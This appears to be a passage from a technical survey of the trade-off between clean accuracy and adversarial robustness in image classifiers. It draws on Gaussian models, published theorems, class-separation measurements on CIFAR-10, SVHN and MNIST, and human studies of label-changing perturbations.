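robust accuracy = Φ( (w·μ − ε‖w‖₁) / ‖w‖₂ )

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. Setting ε to 0 gives the clean accuracy.

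To find the best weights, first give each weight the sign of its feature's mean. The numerator becomes the sum of |wᵢ|(|μᵢ| − ε). A feature whose mean is no larger than ε cannot increase this sum, so its best weight is zero. Among the other features, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that the ratio is largest when |wᵢ| is proportional to |μᵢ| − ε. The best weights are therefore:

wᵢ = sign(μᵢ) · max(|μᵢ| − ε, 0)

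Without an attack, the best weights equal the feature means. An attack of radius ε shrinks each weight by the same amount, which hardly affects strong features but removes weak ones.

Suppose one strong feature has mean 2 and 100 weak features each have mean 0.2. A single weak feature predicts the label correctly only 58% of the time, but the 100 weak features together are as informative as the strong one. The table shows what happens as the radius grows.

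| ε | Weak weight ÷ strong weight | Clean error | Error under attack at ε | Standard classifier's error under the same attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.23% | 0.23% | 0.23% |
| 0.05 | 0.077 | 0.25% | 0.69% | 0.74% |
| 0.1 | 0.053 | 0.35% | 1.59% | 2.02% |
| 0.15 | 0.027 | 0.71% | 2.77% | 4.83% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 2.28% | 3.59% | 10.15% |
| 1 | 0 | 2.28% | 15.87% | over 99.99% |

In this example, raising ε from 0 to 0.05 adds 0.02 points of clean error, and raising it from 0.15 to 0.2 adds 1.57 points. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and SVHN also falls slowly at first and then faster. Clean error in the example then stays at 2.28% until ε reaches 2, because the classifier uses only the strong feature. Beyond that radius, no linear classifier does better under attack than one that always predicts the same class.

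Image classifiers show no such plateau, and on CIFAR-10 clean accuracy was still falling at 24/255. This disagreement is not very serious, since the example has a plateau only because its features come in two strengths. If the means were spread over a wide range, each increase in the radius would remove a few more features and accuracy would keep falling. A more serious problem is that the example's features are fixed and independent, whereas a deep network builds its own features out of correlated pixels, and adversarial training can change which ones it builds.

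### The same classes under an L2 budget

An L2 attack subtracts ε‖w‖₂ instead, and the ‖w‖₂ cancels:

robust accuracy = Φ( w·μ / ‖w‖₂ − ε )

The attack now reduces every linear classifier's margin by the same amount, so the weights that are best on clean inputs are also best under attack. In the example, clean error stays at 0.23% at every radius below ‖μ‖₂, which is √8 or about 2.83. Above that radius, giving every input the same answer is again the best defence, and clean error jumps to 50%.

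In this 101-dimensional example, the L∞ ball of radius 0.2 fits inside an L2 ball of radius 2.01. Training against the L∞ ball raises clean error tenfold, but training against the larger L2 ball does not raise it at all. So a larger ball does not necessarily reduce clean accuracy more. The reduction depends on whether the attack damages some useful features more than others.

Real networks do lose clean accuracy under L2 budgets, so some assumption in this example must be wrong for images. An obvious candidate is that all features have the same variance. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, gives the best weights for any covariance matrix Σ, at radii below ‖μ‖₂:

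w = (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, where τ solves τ‖(Σ + τI)⁻¹μ‖₂ = ε

At ε = 0, τ is zero and, if the features are uncorrelated, the classifier weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance. As ε grows, τ grows and differences in variance matter less. If all the useful features have the same variance, this changes only the length of w, and clean accuracy stays the same. Otherwise the direction of w changes and clean accuracy falls, even with unlimited data.

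Clean accuracy can fall steeply as ε grows. Suppose the data has one feature with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and another with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.1. The second feature is more reliable, since its mean is two standard deviations from zero, but an attacker can reverse it with a much smaller change. The best classifier for each ε has a clean error of 1.3% at ε = 0, 1.7% at 0.1 and 13.9% at 0.5. Photographs probably resemble this case more than the equal-variance one, because broad areas of light and dark vary far more than fine texture does.

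Robust training also lowers clean accuracy when class sizes are unequal. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) shows that no classifier minimises both clean and robust error when one Gaussian class is more common than the other. The attack reduces the effective distance between the class means, so the boundary that minimises robust error moves further towards the rarer class as the radius grows. CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in each class, so this cannot explain the loss of clean accuracy there.

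### Many weak features and one strong one

Tsipras and colleagues designed a similar model to show that the loss of clean accuracy can come from the data rather than a poor training method. One strong feature equals the label y with probability p, say 95%, and −y otherwise. Another d features, the weak ones, are Gaussian with variance 1 and a tiny mean of ηy. The average of the weak features has a standard deviation of 1/√d, so its sign is correct more than 99% of the time if η is at least 3/√d. But an L∞ attacker with radius 2η can shift the mean of every weak feature from ηy to −ηy, which makes these features look as if they came from the other class.

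By the theorem, any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p) at radius 2η or more. With p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%.

This is because some attacked inputs look exactly like clean inputs of the other class. If an attacked input from class +1 has a correct strong feature, that feature points to +1 and the weak features point to −1, just as in a clean input from class −1 with a misleading strong feature. A classifier that outputs −1 classifies the clean input correctly and the attacked one incorrectly. The strong feature is misleading in a fraction 1 − p of clean inputs, so a classifier with clean error δ can output +1 for at most a fraction δ/(1 − p) of those inputs. It therefore classifies at most the same fraction of the matching attacked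 inputs correctly, and those attacked inputs make up a fraction p of all inputs. Including the remaining attacked inputs does not raise the bound.

The theorem does not cover radii below 2η. For larger radii, Tsipras and colleagues analysed a linear support vector machine trained on unlimited data, with η at least 4/√d and p at most 0.975. Standard training gives more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training at any radius below 1 gives clean and robust accuracy that both equal p. Clean accuracy therefore drops once and then stays level, as in the Gaussian example.

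If the number of weak features equals the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, the theorem's critical radius is about 0.11 standard deviations. For pixel values with a standard deviation of 0.2, this radius is about 5.5/255, which is close to the usual budget. The agreement is probably a coincidence, because the theorem requires independent weak features and pixel values are strongly correlated.

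Better support comes from linear classifiers trained on MNIST. The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels only weakly correlated with the label, while the robust one did not use pixels below some level of correlation. Standard training on the well-correlated pixels alone also produced a robust classifier, and adding weaker ones raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness.

The model's most questionable premise is that no classifier is both accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues defend it by noting that nobody has shown humans to be both, and that humans make many mistakes on image benchmarks. But the classes in the usual image datasets are rarely close enough to overlap at the customary radii, and another explanation attributes the loss of clean accuracy to training that makes features more robust than the task requires. The theorem proves that such a loss can be unavoidable,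 but it doesn't establish how much of the loss on CIFAR-10 is unavoidable.

### Thresholds in linear regression

In linear regression, a small radius can have no effect at all. Let eᵢ be the prediction error on training example i. By the exact formula, adversarial training minimises the average of (|eᵢ| + ε‖w‖*)², which expands to:

average of eᵢ² + 2ε‖w‖* · average of |eᵢ| + ε²‖w‖*²

If there are more features than examples, many choices of weights fit the training data perfectly. The one with the smallest ‖w‖* is the minimum-norm interpolator. Shrinking its weights slightly lowers the adversarial training loss by an amount proportional to ε², but it also introduces errors that raise the loss by an amount proportional to ε. At a small enough radius ε, the increase is larger than the reduction, so shrinking the weights does not help.

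Ribeiro and colleagues prove that the minimum-norm interpolator remains optimal for adversarial training up to a threshold radius that can be computed exactly from the training data. With one example, where y = 1 and x has length 1, the threshold is 1. The best model fits the example perfectly below that radius and has all-zero weights above it. With more examples, there is usually a range of radii where the best model has nonzero weights but doesn't fit the data perfectly. In simulations with 60 examples and 200 features, training error rose abruptly from zero at the predicted radius.

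For L2 budgets, this theory predicts that adversarial training does not change clean accuracy when the radius is below the threshold. Ordinary gradient descent started from zero weights already finds the interpolator with the smallest L2 norm, and adversarial training finds the same one. This resembles the ImageNet results, where clean accuracy hardly changed up to an L2 radius of 0.05. For L∞ budgets, adversarial training with even the smallest radius instead finds the interpolator with the smallest L1 norm. On a dataset that predicts traits of wheat from its genes, this L1 interpolator had the lower test error when the number of features was large.

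Ribeiro and colleagues also bound the prediction error for L∞ training when the radius is proportional to √(log p / n), for n examples and p features. This suggested radius shrinks as the dataset grows, which agrees with what Tsipras and colleagues saw when they added images. However, an upper bound on the error does not establish which radius is best.

The effective penalty changes during training because the middle term in the expansion depends on the current errors. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) shows that for Gaussian inputs, L2 adversarial least squares behaves like ordinary least squares with a learning rate and weight penalty that both adapt over time. Even with noiseless labels, no constant learning rate guarantees steady progress towards the best weights, whereas one can in standard training. This makes it more plausible that part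 of the clean accuracy lost at large radii comes from training that falls short of the optimum.

These results mainly assume that the model is linear in fixed features, which is not true of deep networks. The perfect fit is also harder to achieve with a deep network, because adversarial training would have to reach zero error on perturbed images.

### Small training sets and strong attackers

More training data can make an adversarially trained classifier worse on clean inputs. Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020) prove this in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* for two Gaussian classes and an L∞ budget ε. Their training loss is −y(w·x), with every weight limited to between −W and W. If the average of yxᵢ over the training set exceeds ε in absolute value, the best weight for feature i is W with the sign of that average. Otherwise, the best weight is zero.

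With few examples, the average is noisy, so even a feature too weak to survive the attack sometimes gets a weight. With many examples, the average is close to the true mean, so the model almost certainly uses a feature if its mean is above ε and ignores it if its mean is below ε. The table applies this rule to a feature with mean 1 and standard deviation 2, the values used in the simulations. It gives the expected value of y(w·x) on clean inputs as a share of its maximum.

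| Training examples | ε = 0 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 95% | 84% | 16% |
| 100 | 100% | 99% | 1% |

More data improves clean performance at a radius of 0.5, where Min and colleagues call the adversary weak, and reduces it at 1.5, where they call it strong. For any fixed number of examples, clean performance falls as the radius grows, slowly at first and fastest when the radius is near the feature's mean. With more data, this gradual decline becomes a sharp drop.

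They also describe a medium regime, at radii just below the mean, where more data helps, then hurts, then helps again. Their plots show this pattern, but minimising the loss exactly as they define it does not produce it. At any radius below the mean, each added example makes a correct weight more likely and a reversed one less likely, so the expected clean loss can only fall. The medium regime therefore needs checking before anyone relies on it.

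The extra images that Gowal and colleagues used raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the usual budget, so the strong regime does not describe that case. In this simple model, their result would mean that most useful features lie above the threshold. The linear loss is also a poor proxy for accuracy, because it keeps falling as the margin grows on examples the classifier already gets right.

With limited data, adversarial training can reduce clean accuracy even when a perfect robust classifier exists, a trade-off that Raghunathan and colleagues studied in 2020. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020) shows that the avoidable part of the robust error is proportional to the number of features divided by the number of examples. This error also grows exponentially as the attack weakens the signal relative to the noise, so a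 larger radius requires more data to keep it at the same level.

### Attacks aimed at the signal

*Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2023) analyses an attacker who changes only the feature that determines the class. That feature equals +r/2 or −r/2, and the others are Gaussian noise. A classifier that uses only the informative feature is always right, and no attack with a radius below r/2 can fool it. But there are fewer training examples than features, so a classifier can also separate the training examples by their noise.

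Adversarial training moves every example towards the true boundary by ε, which leaves a distance of r/2 − ε along the informative feature. The noise still separates the examples by some distance γ. The classifier with the largest margin weights the two in proportion to these distances, so a larger radius makes it rely more on noise. If the noise has variance 1, its clean error is:

clean error = Φ( −(r/2)(r/2 − ε) / γ )

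Clarysse and colleagues ran simulations with 1,000 features, 50 examples and r = 12, for which γ is about 4.5. The formula gives a clean error below 0.01% at ε = 3, about 2% at 4.5, 9% at 5 and 25% at 5.5. These values reproduce the slow start and later acceleration of the measured curve without any weak features. Robust error, which adversarial training is meant to reduce, also rises with the training radius here.

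They found the same effect on photographs of birds when the attacker could brighten or darken the bird. With 20 training images, adversarial training increased robust error because clean error rose by more than the classifier's sensitivity to the attack fell. With enough images, it reduced robust error. Under an ordinary pixel budget, by contrast, the attacker usually makes most of the change in directions unrelated to the features that identify a bird. CIFAR-10 also has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so examples are scarce relative to dimensions only if one counts a network's internal features or weights as the dimensions.

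### Classifiers that are not linear

A linear classifier may lose clean accuracy only because its boundary cannot bend. In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) allow any boundary and study how far the most robust one lies from the one with the lowest clean error. The distance is at most proportional to ε if the boundary with the lowest clean error is smooth, and at most proportional to √ε if it has corners. Both results require class densities that vary smoothly and cross cleanly at the boundary.

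These results measure how far the decision boundary moves, and the loss in clean accuracy can be estimated from that distance. Near the boundary with the best clean accuracy, the two classes are almost equally likely, so misplacing the boundary causes few extra errors. Moving it a distance t lowers clean accuracy by an amount roughly proportional to t². If the boundary is smooth, the loss would then be at most proportional to ε², as with the gradient penalty and the Gaussian example at small radii.

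The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues holds for any classifier, although Morris and colleagues describe it as a limit on linear classifiers when they contrast it with their own result. Only the Tsipras result about support vector machines is specific to linear classifiers. The theorem and the Morris result can both be true because Tsipras and colleagues fix a radius large enough to reverse the weak features, and the bound of Morris and colleagues contains a constant that can be large for such data.

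With finite data, the guarantee requires the number of examples to grow like 1/ε raised to a power between 1.5 and 3 times the dimension. For images with 3,072 pixel values, no dataset could be nearly large enough.

In *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026) show how the radius and dataset size jointly determine how much a classifier should smooth. Their classifier fits a simple function in each small cell of the input space. For n examples in d dimensions and an L2 radius r, the best cell width is roughly the larger of n^(−1/(2β+d)) and r^(1/(β+1)), where β measures how smoothly the class probabilities vary. The radius at which these two terms are equal is another threshold below which the classifier should smooth as much as it would without an attacker.

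With 50,000 examples, β = 1 and constants ignored, the threshold is about 0.004 in two dimensions and 0.99 in 3,072. This implies that CIFAR-10's L2 budget of 0.5 would not reduce clean accuracy, but it does. The same theory implies that 50,000 examples are far too few to learn anything useful in 3,072 dimensions. Both predictions fail because the theory assumes that inputs fill the cube of possible pixel values, while photographs occupy only a tiny part of it.

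In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) analyse a two-layer neural network on inputs that each combine a few patterns from a large dictionary. Standard training reaches nearly perfect clean accuracy but almost no robustness, because each neuron picks up a faint mixture of all the patterns besides the one it mainly detects. The mixture barely affects clean inputs, but an attacker can exploit it. Adversarial training removes it, and the network becomes nearly perfect under attack too. No linear classifier can match this robustness on the same data, even when one can separate the clean classes.

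If photographs were like these inputs, a network could become robust without losing clean accuracy. In experiments on CIFAR-10, a 34-layer residual network went from over 80% clean accuracy and no robustness to just over 65% clean and 42% robust accuracy. Most of its neurons changed little, as the theory predicts, but the network still lost clean accuracy.

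## Whether the balls of different classes overlap at the usual radii

In the standard datasets, images of different classes do not seem to be close enough for their balls to overlap at the usual radii. The closest CIFAR-10 training images of different classes are more than three times as far apart as the distance at which balls of radius 8/255 would meet. If the balls did overlap, adversarial training would have to lose accuracy however well it was done. Gaussian classes, by contrast, overlap even without an attacker, so a classifier for them must make some errors, and an attack adds more.

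### The overlap argument

Suppose two images x and x′ belong to different classes and lie at most 2ε apart. Their midpoint is at distance ‖x − x′‖/2 ≤ ε from each, so it lies in both balls. No classifier can be correct throughout both balls, because it would have to give the midpoint two different labels.

The midpoint of two images is a valid image, because averaging two pixel values between 0 and 1 gives another value in that range. If the images are more than 2ε apart, their ε-balls cannot share a point, by the triangle inequality.

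Overlap limits robust accuracy directly but clean accuracy only indirectly. When the balls around x and x′, two images of different classes, overlap, a classifier can still label both images correctly and make its errors somewhere between them. But if it gives one answer throughout each ball, as TRADES encourages, it must give the same answer in both, because they share a point, and it then misclassifies at least one of the two clean images. For overlap to explain a loss of eight or ten points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, a sizeable share of the images would need a neighbour of a different class close enough for their balls to overlap.

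### Distances between classes in four datasets

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how far apart the classes are. They searched the training set exhaustively to find the L∞ distance from each training image to the nearest one with a different label, and recorded the smallest of these distances. The table compares this minimum with 2ε, first at the radii they used and then, where those differ, at the usual ones. Restricted ImageNet is a nine-class selection from ImageNet.

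| Dataset | Radius ε | Smallest distance between classes | Distance ÷ 2ε | Radius at which balls first touch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 3.7 | 0.37 |
| MNIST | 0.3 (customary) | 0.737 | 1.2 | 0.37 |
| SVHN | 8/255 | 0.094 | 1.5 | 12/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.212 | 3.4 | 27/255 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 18 | 23/255 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 4/255 (customary) | 0.180 | 5.7 | 23/255 |

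Yang and colleagues describe the separation as three to seven times the usual radius. That overstates the safety margin, because balls touch when their centres are 2ε apart, not ε, and because 0.1 is a small radius for MNIST. Still, every ratio in the table is above 1. Distances from test images to differently labelled training images are slightly larger, at 0.220 for CIFAR-10 and 0.110 for SVHN.

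These figures leave out a few images. The researchers removed three of the 73,257 SVHN training images: two copies of one picture, labelled once as a one and once as a five, and another picture clearly mislabelled as a one. In Restricted ImageNet they found three pictures that each appear twice, labelled once as a cat and once as a dog, and two other very noisy images. Identical images with different labels conflict even at radius zero, but each pair forces only one error, which on SVHN is about 0.001% of the training set. Removing these images therefore hardly affects the argument.

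Measured clean accuracy falls before the training balls of different classes overlap. On CIFAR-10, it was down to 40% at 24/255, although the first pair of balls would touch only at 27/255. On SVHN, it had dropped by almost 16 points at 12/255, where the first pair just meets.

The accuracy losses across datasets also don't follow the order this explanation predicts. In Yang and colleagues' experiments with TRADES at the same β and radius, clean accuracy fell by 4.0 points on SVHN and 9.4 on CIFAR-10, although the CIFAR-10 classes are more than twice as far apart. MNIST has the smallest ratio of class separation to radius at its usual radius, yet it loses almost no clean accuracy.

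### From separated classes to a robust classifier

If the classes are at least 2r apart, a simple classifier can be perfectly accurate and robust to perturbations of up to r. It measures the distance from the input to the nearest image that could occur in each class, and picks the class with the smallest distance. An attacker who moves an image by less than r leaves it within r of its own class and more than r from all the others, so the answer stays the same. Yang and colleagues prove this and also show that the distances, divided by r, change by at most 1/r per unit of movement, so the classifier needs no sudden jumps near the data.

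They conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes from current training methods and is not inherent. To check that ordinary networks can represent a classifier that is both accurate and robust, they trained some with the test images included. On CIFAR-10, a wide residual network reached 100.00% clean accuracy and 99.99% robust accuracy at a radius of 0.031. The figures for SVHN were 100.00% and 99.90%. Because the networks had seen the test images, the experiment doesn't measure accuracy on new images, but it shows that neither the architecture nor any conflict between these particular images forces the loss of accuracy.

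When the same researchers used ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the loss of clean accuracy appeared almost entirely on new images. The network scored 99.84% on the training set and 83.51% on the test set, compared with 100.00% and 93.81% for standard training. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to reduce overfitting, raised clean test accuracy to 85.20%. For TRADES with β = 3, dropout raised clean accuracy from 85.55% to 86.43% and robust accuracy from 46.63% to 49.01%. Dropout cannot move the images farther apart, so at least the part of the loss it recovered was not caused by images being too close together. However, these are single runs, and the best clean accuracy among them was still more than seven points below that of standard training.

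At larger radii, networks have trouble fitting even the clean training images. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs and found that at 16/255 its error on clean training images hardly reached zero. The paper attributes this to insufficient capacity, since the network has to fit a whole neighbourhood around each image instead of a point. Slow optimisation could produce a similar result. Overlap cannot be the reason, because 16/255 is well below 27/255, the radius at which overlap could begin.

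### Counting the unavoidable errors

The smallest distance in a dataset depends on a single pair of images. A better measure is how many errors the conflicts force on the best possible classifier. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, calculate this for two classes:

1. Take n images from each class.
2. Link every pair of images from different classes that lie within 2ε of each other.
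3. Choose as many links as possible without using any image twice. Call the number of chosen links M.
4. Each chosen link costs at least one error under attack, so the robust error is at least M/(2n).

The name comes from optimal transport, the problem of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. Here the cost is 0 for moving an image onto one that it conflicts with and 1 for moving it onto any other. Some classifier achieves the bound on the chosen images. If 400 links can be chosen among 2,000 images per class, the best robust error is 10%. If 2,000 links can be chosen, it is 50%, no better than guessing.

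They applied the method to classes 3 and 7 of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (where the classes are cats and horses), with 2,000 training images per class. With an L∞ budget, the bound for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST was almost always zero below a radius of 0.5, at which an attacker can turn any image uniformly grey. For CIFAR-10, it rose above zero only after 0.2, or 51/255, which is more than six times the usual radius.

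The 2019 study concentrates on L2 budgets because they produce conflicts at less extreme radii. Adversarial training stopped converging beyond an L2 radius of 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. The researchers suspect that many perturbed images lie close to the boundary beyond these radii. Even where training converged, the networks made more errors than the bound requires, and the gap widened with the radius, most of all on CIFAR-10.

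*Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2021) later extended the method to bound cross-entropy, the loss that networks minimise during training. If two images conflict, the probabilities that a classifier guarantees for their correct classes can add up to at most 1, so the best it can do for an isolated pair is to give each class one half at the shared point. Trained networks came closer to the best possible cross-entropy than to the best possible error rate. Training on cross-entropy instead of the error rate therefore explains some of the gap, but according to the paper it isn't the only cause.

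With more than two classes, three balls can overlap in two ways. If each pair overlaps but no point lies in all three, a classifier can be right half the time on each of three equally common images. If one point lies in all three, the classifier can be right only a third of the time on average. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) includes conflicts among three or more classes when calculating the optimum. It reports that adversarially trained networks fall much further short of the optimum than in the two-class case, which means they have more avoidable error.

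All these calculations treat each label as certain. If people split 70 to 30 on whether a blurred photograph shows a cat or a dog, no classifier can be right about it more than 70% of the time, even without an attack. A robust classifier also has to give the same answer for the images around that photograph, including any that most people would call a dog. Uncertain labels can therefore limit accuracy even at radii where the distances between labelled images suggest no limit. The SVHN digit labelled both one and five is a small example, but a dataset with one label per image usually doesn't record this uncertainty.

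### A classifier that uses the separation directly

The one-nearest-neighbour classifier (1NN) gives each input the label of the closest training image. This is the robust classifier described above, but using only the available training images instead of the whole class. Hagai and Weiss prove that 1NN with L2 distance is robust on every training image up to half the distance between the classes. If a test image is closer to the nearest training image of the right class than to the nearest one of any wrong class by more than δ, no L2 perturbation smaller than δ/2 can change the prediction.

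They compared 1NN with TRADES on all 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. TRADES trained an 18-layer residual network against L∞ perturbations of 8/255, first with recommended settings and then with the best of 600 settings for each pair. The table gives average accuracy in percent, where random guessing would score 50% on clean images:

| Test | 1NN | TRADES, recommended | TRADES, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
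| Clean test images | 75.11 | 95.24 | 92.71 |
| L∞ 8/255, training images | 100 | 61.60 | 74.64 |
| L∞ 8/255, test images | 58.76 | 58.51 | 73.36 |
| L2 1.74, training images | 100 | 14.36 | 29.31 |
| L2 1.74, test images | 52.96 | 14.07 | 27.87 |

1NN's perfect L2 score on training images at a radius of 1.74 also shows that no balls of different classes overlap at that radius, which is more than three times the customary L2 budget of 0.5. If any did, an attack could move one of the two closest images of different classes just past the midpoint between them. The moved image would be nearer to the other image than to any image of its own class, because a nearer image of its own class would form an even closer pair with the other image. 1NN would therefore have misclassified it. So the cats and horses on which adversarial training stopped converging beyond 1.5 were still perfectly separable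 somewhat past that radius.

On Fashion-MNIST, by contrast, 1NN averaged 92.77% on training images at an L2 radius of 8.4, so some balls overlap there. That radius is far larger than the one at which adversarial training broke down.

1NN does much worse on test images, getting a quarter of the clean CIFAR-10 ones wrong even with only two classes to choose from. Hagai and Weiss prove that its robust accuracy on test images approaches 100% as the training set grows without limit, because every new image eventually has a near-identical neighbour of its own class. But with 10,000 training images per pair of classes, the nearest neighbour is often from the wrong class, so they do not recommend 1NN on raw pixels. 1NN is useful here as a test of the separation argument, and it shows that gaps between the training images are a poor guide to new images.

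(The experiment can't tell us how much clean accuracy TRADES loses. The standard network averaged only 86.02%, below both versions of TRADES, while the 2019 study's network of the same depth reached 97% on cats and horses. The standard baseline was probably badly trained.)

### How much the separation proves

An experiment by Yang and colleagues weakens their own argument. When they shuffled the labels at random, the smallest distance between differently labelled images in the CIFAR-10 training set fell from 0.212 to 0.125, which they take as evidence that the real classes are better separated than arbitrary ones. But 0.125 is about twice the 0.063 needed at 8/255, so a perfectly robust classifier of the training set would exist even if the labels were meaningless. The average distance to the nearest differently labelled image barely changed, from 0.479 to 0.476. At this radius, the separation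 mostly reflects how sparsely 50,000 images fill a space of 3,072 dimensions.

A finite sample also overstates the separation of the population, since adding images can reduce the smallest distance between classes but never increase it. With 4,000 cats and horses, no conflict appeared until 0.2, while in the full training set of ten classes the first appears at 0.106. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not prove separation for the whole distribution, but they argue that close pairs must be rare because none turned up in the test set. This argument is reasonable for distances to the training images. With no such case among 10,000 test images, the share of new images within 2ε of a differently labelled training image is very likely below 0.03%. However, a much larger share of new images could lie that close to some image of another class that nobody has collected.

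Even if the population is separated, the robust classifier may be impossible to learn from the available data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that for any dataset size there is a family of distributions that each have a classifier with 100% robust accuracy, but on which every learning method has an average robust accuracy below 51%. A simple learning method still always finds a linear classifier with 100% clean accuracy, because the sign of one coordinate gives the label in every distribution. The robust rule differs between distributions, and the training examples don't contain enough information to identify it. The family is artificial, and the theorem does not establish that photographs behave this way, but it shows that better training won't necessarily find a robust classifier even when one exists.

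I find the narrower conclusion much safer: conflicts between the labelled images do not explain the clean accuracy lost on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

The distances are measured only between images in the datasets, which don't include the nearest image that a person would label differently. Some of the possible images between a photograph of a cat and the closest photograph of a dog may look more like a dog than a cat. The distance from a CIFAR-10 image to a real change of label could therefore be well below 0.212, and searching the dataset for neighbours cannot reveal it.

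## Perturbations inside the ball that change the true label

Adversarial training assigns each image's label to every point in the ball around that image. If the ball around a handwritten 3 contains an image that people would read as a 5, the network learns to classify that image as a 3. People read some MNIST digits as a different number after an L∞ change of 0.3, although balls of that radius around training digits of different classes don't overlap.

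A label-changing perturbation stays within the radius but changes the true label, meaning the class that human judges would give the image. A model that keeps its old answer after such a change shows excessive invariance. With an ordinary adversarial example, people see the same class as before and the model changes its answer. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, study how the two failures are related. For an image that the model classified correctly before the change, there are four possible outcomes:

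| | Model keeps its answer | Model changes its answer |
|---|---|---|
| True label stays the same | Correct | Ordinary adversarial example |
| True label changes | Excessive invariance | Correct if the new answer matches the new label |

Robustness benchmarks compare every answer with the original label, so they give the wrong score when a perturbation changes the true label. They count a model that keeps the original label (excessive invariance) as correct and a model that correctly switches to the new label as fooled.

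A perturbation that only makes a digit unreadable does not change its true label in this sense. Tramèr and colleagues put such images in a separate "garbage class" and count a label as changed only when people see a definite new class.

### Why no single radius is right

Let O(x + δ) be the label that people give to a perturbed image. For an image x with true label y, the size of the smallest label-changing perturbation is:

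ε*(x) = min { ‖δ‖ : O(x + δ) is a class other than y }

If the training radius is below ε*(x), the ball around x contains no label-changing perturbation. But ε*(x) differs between images, so a radius that is safe for one can be too large for another.

For a single image x, some changes that preserve the label are larger than the smallest change that alters it. Moving a handwritten digit one pixel to the side can change some pixel values from 0 to 1, the largest L∞ change possible, without changing how people read the digit. Let x₁ be the shifted digit and x₂ the nearest image to x that people would label differently, at distance ε*(x), and suppose x₁ is farther from x than x₂ is. A ball with a radius below ε*(x) excludes x₁, so training doesn't protect the network against that shift. A ball large enough to include x₁ also includes x₂, so a network that assigns x's label throughout the ball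 misclassifies x₂.

This problem would disappear if distance agreed with human labels, so that every image of x's class was closer to x than any image of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task. Given the distance and one labelled example of each class, one could classify any new image correctly by finding the nearest example, which would always belong to the same class. Conversely, a perfect classifier provides such a distance, which is 0 if two images get the same label and 1 otherwise.

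A distance can improve on L∞ without the perfect agreement that the lemma rules out as an easy starting point. One candidate is LPIPS, which compares the internal features that two images produce in a trained network. Addepalli and colleagues found that LPIPS could separate label-preserving from label-changing perturbations when they computed it with an adversarially trained network, but not when they used AlexNet, an early image classifier, with standard training. This fits the lemma, since the better distance came from a network that already classifies more as people do. However, the researchers treated all perturbations made against a standard network as label-preserving and all those made against an adversarially trained one as label-changing, without using human labels.

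### Handwritten digits that people read differently

Tramèr and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST because it was the only dataset on which researchers had trained networks to withstand large perturbations. They took 100 random test digits and changed them without consulting any network, so that they could use the same images to test many models. The L∞ version works as follows:

1. Choose a target class that suits the digit, such as 7 or 4 for a 1.
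2. Make variants of the training digits in that class by rotating them up to 20 degrees, shifting them up to 6 pixels, shearing them up to 20% and resizing them by up to 50%.
3. Find the variant closest to the test digit.
4. Move each pixel value of the test digit towards that variant by at most ε.

A second version limits the number of changed pixels (the L0 norm) instead of the size of each change. It finds the groups of pixels that differ between the digit and its nearest variant, then tries to keep only the groups needed to change the class. The successful examples changed 25.9 of the 784 pixels on average. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit.

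Forty people each classified 100 digits, half of them unmodified. An example counted as successful if at least 70% of its evaluators gave it the same new label. All evaluators gave the same label to 98 of 100 unmodified digits, and over 90% agreed on the other two. The table shows how often the modifications changed people's answers and, for the automated examples where they did, how often two networks gave the new answer.

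| Perturbation | People chose a new label | Undefended network agreed | Network trained with PGD at L∞ 0.3 agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ 0.3, automated | 21% | 33% | 0% |
| L∞ 0.3, by hand | 26% | – | – |
| L∞ 0.4, automated | 37% | 51% | 16% |
| L∞ 0.4, by hand | 88% | – | – |
| L0, automated | 55% | 80% | 56% |

The undefended network, an 18-layer residual network with standard training, agreed with people on seven of the 21 relabelled digits at 0.3. The PGD-trained network agreed on none. Those are small numbers, but the undefended network also did better at 0.4 and in the L0 test. (The last two results for the PGD-trained network involve changes outside its training ball, so they don't contradict what it was trained to do.)

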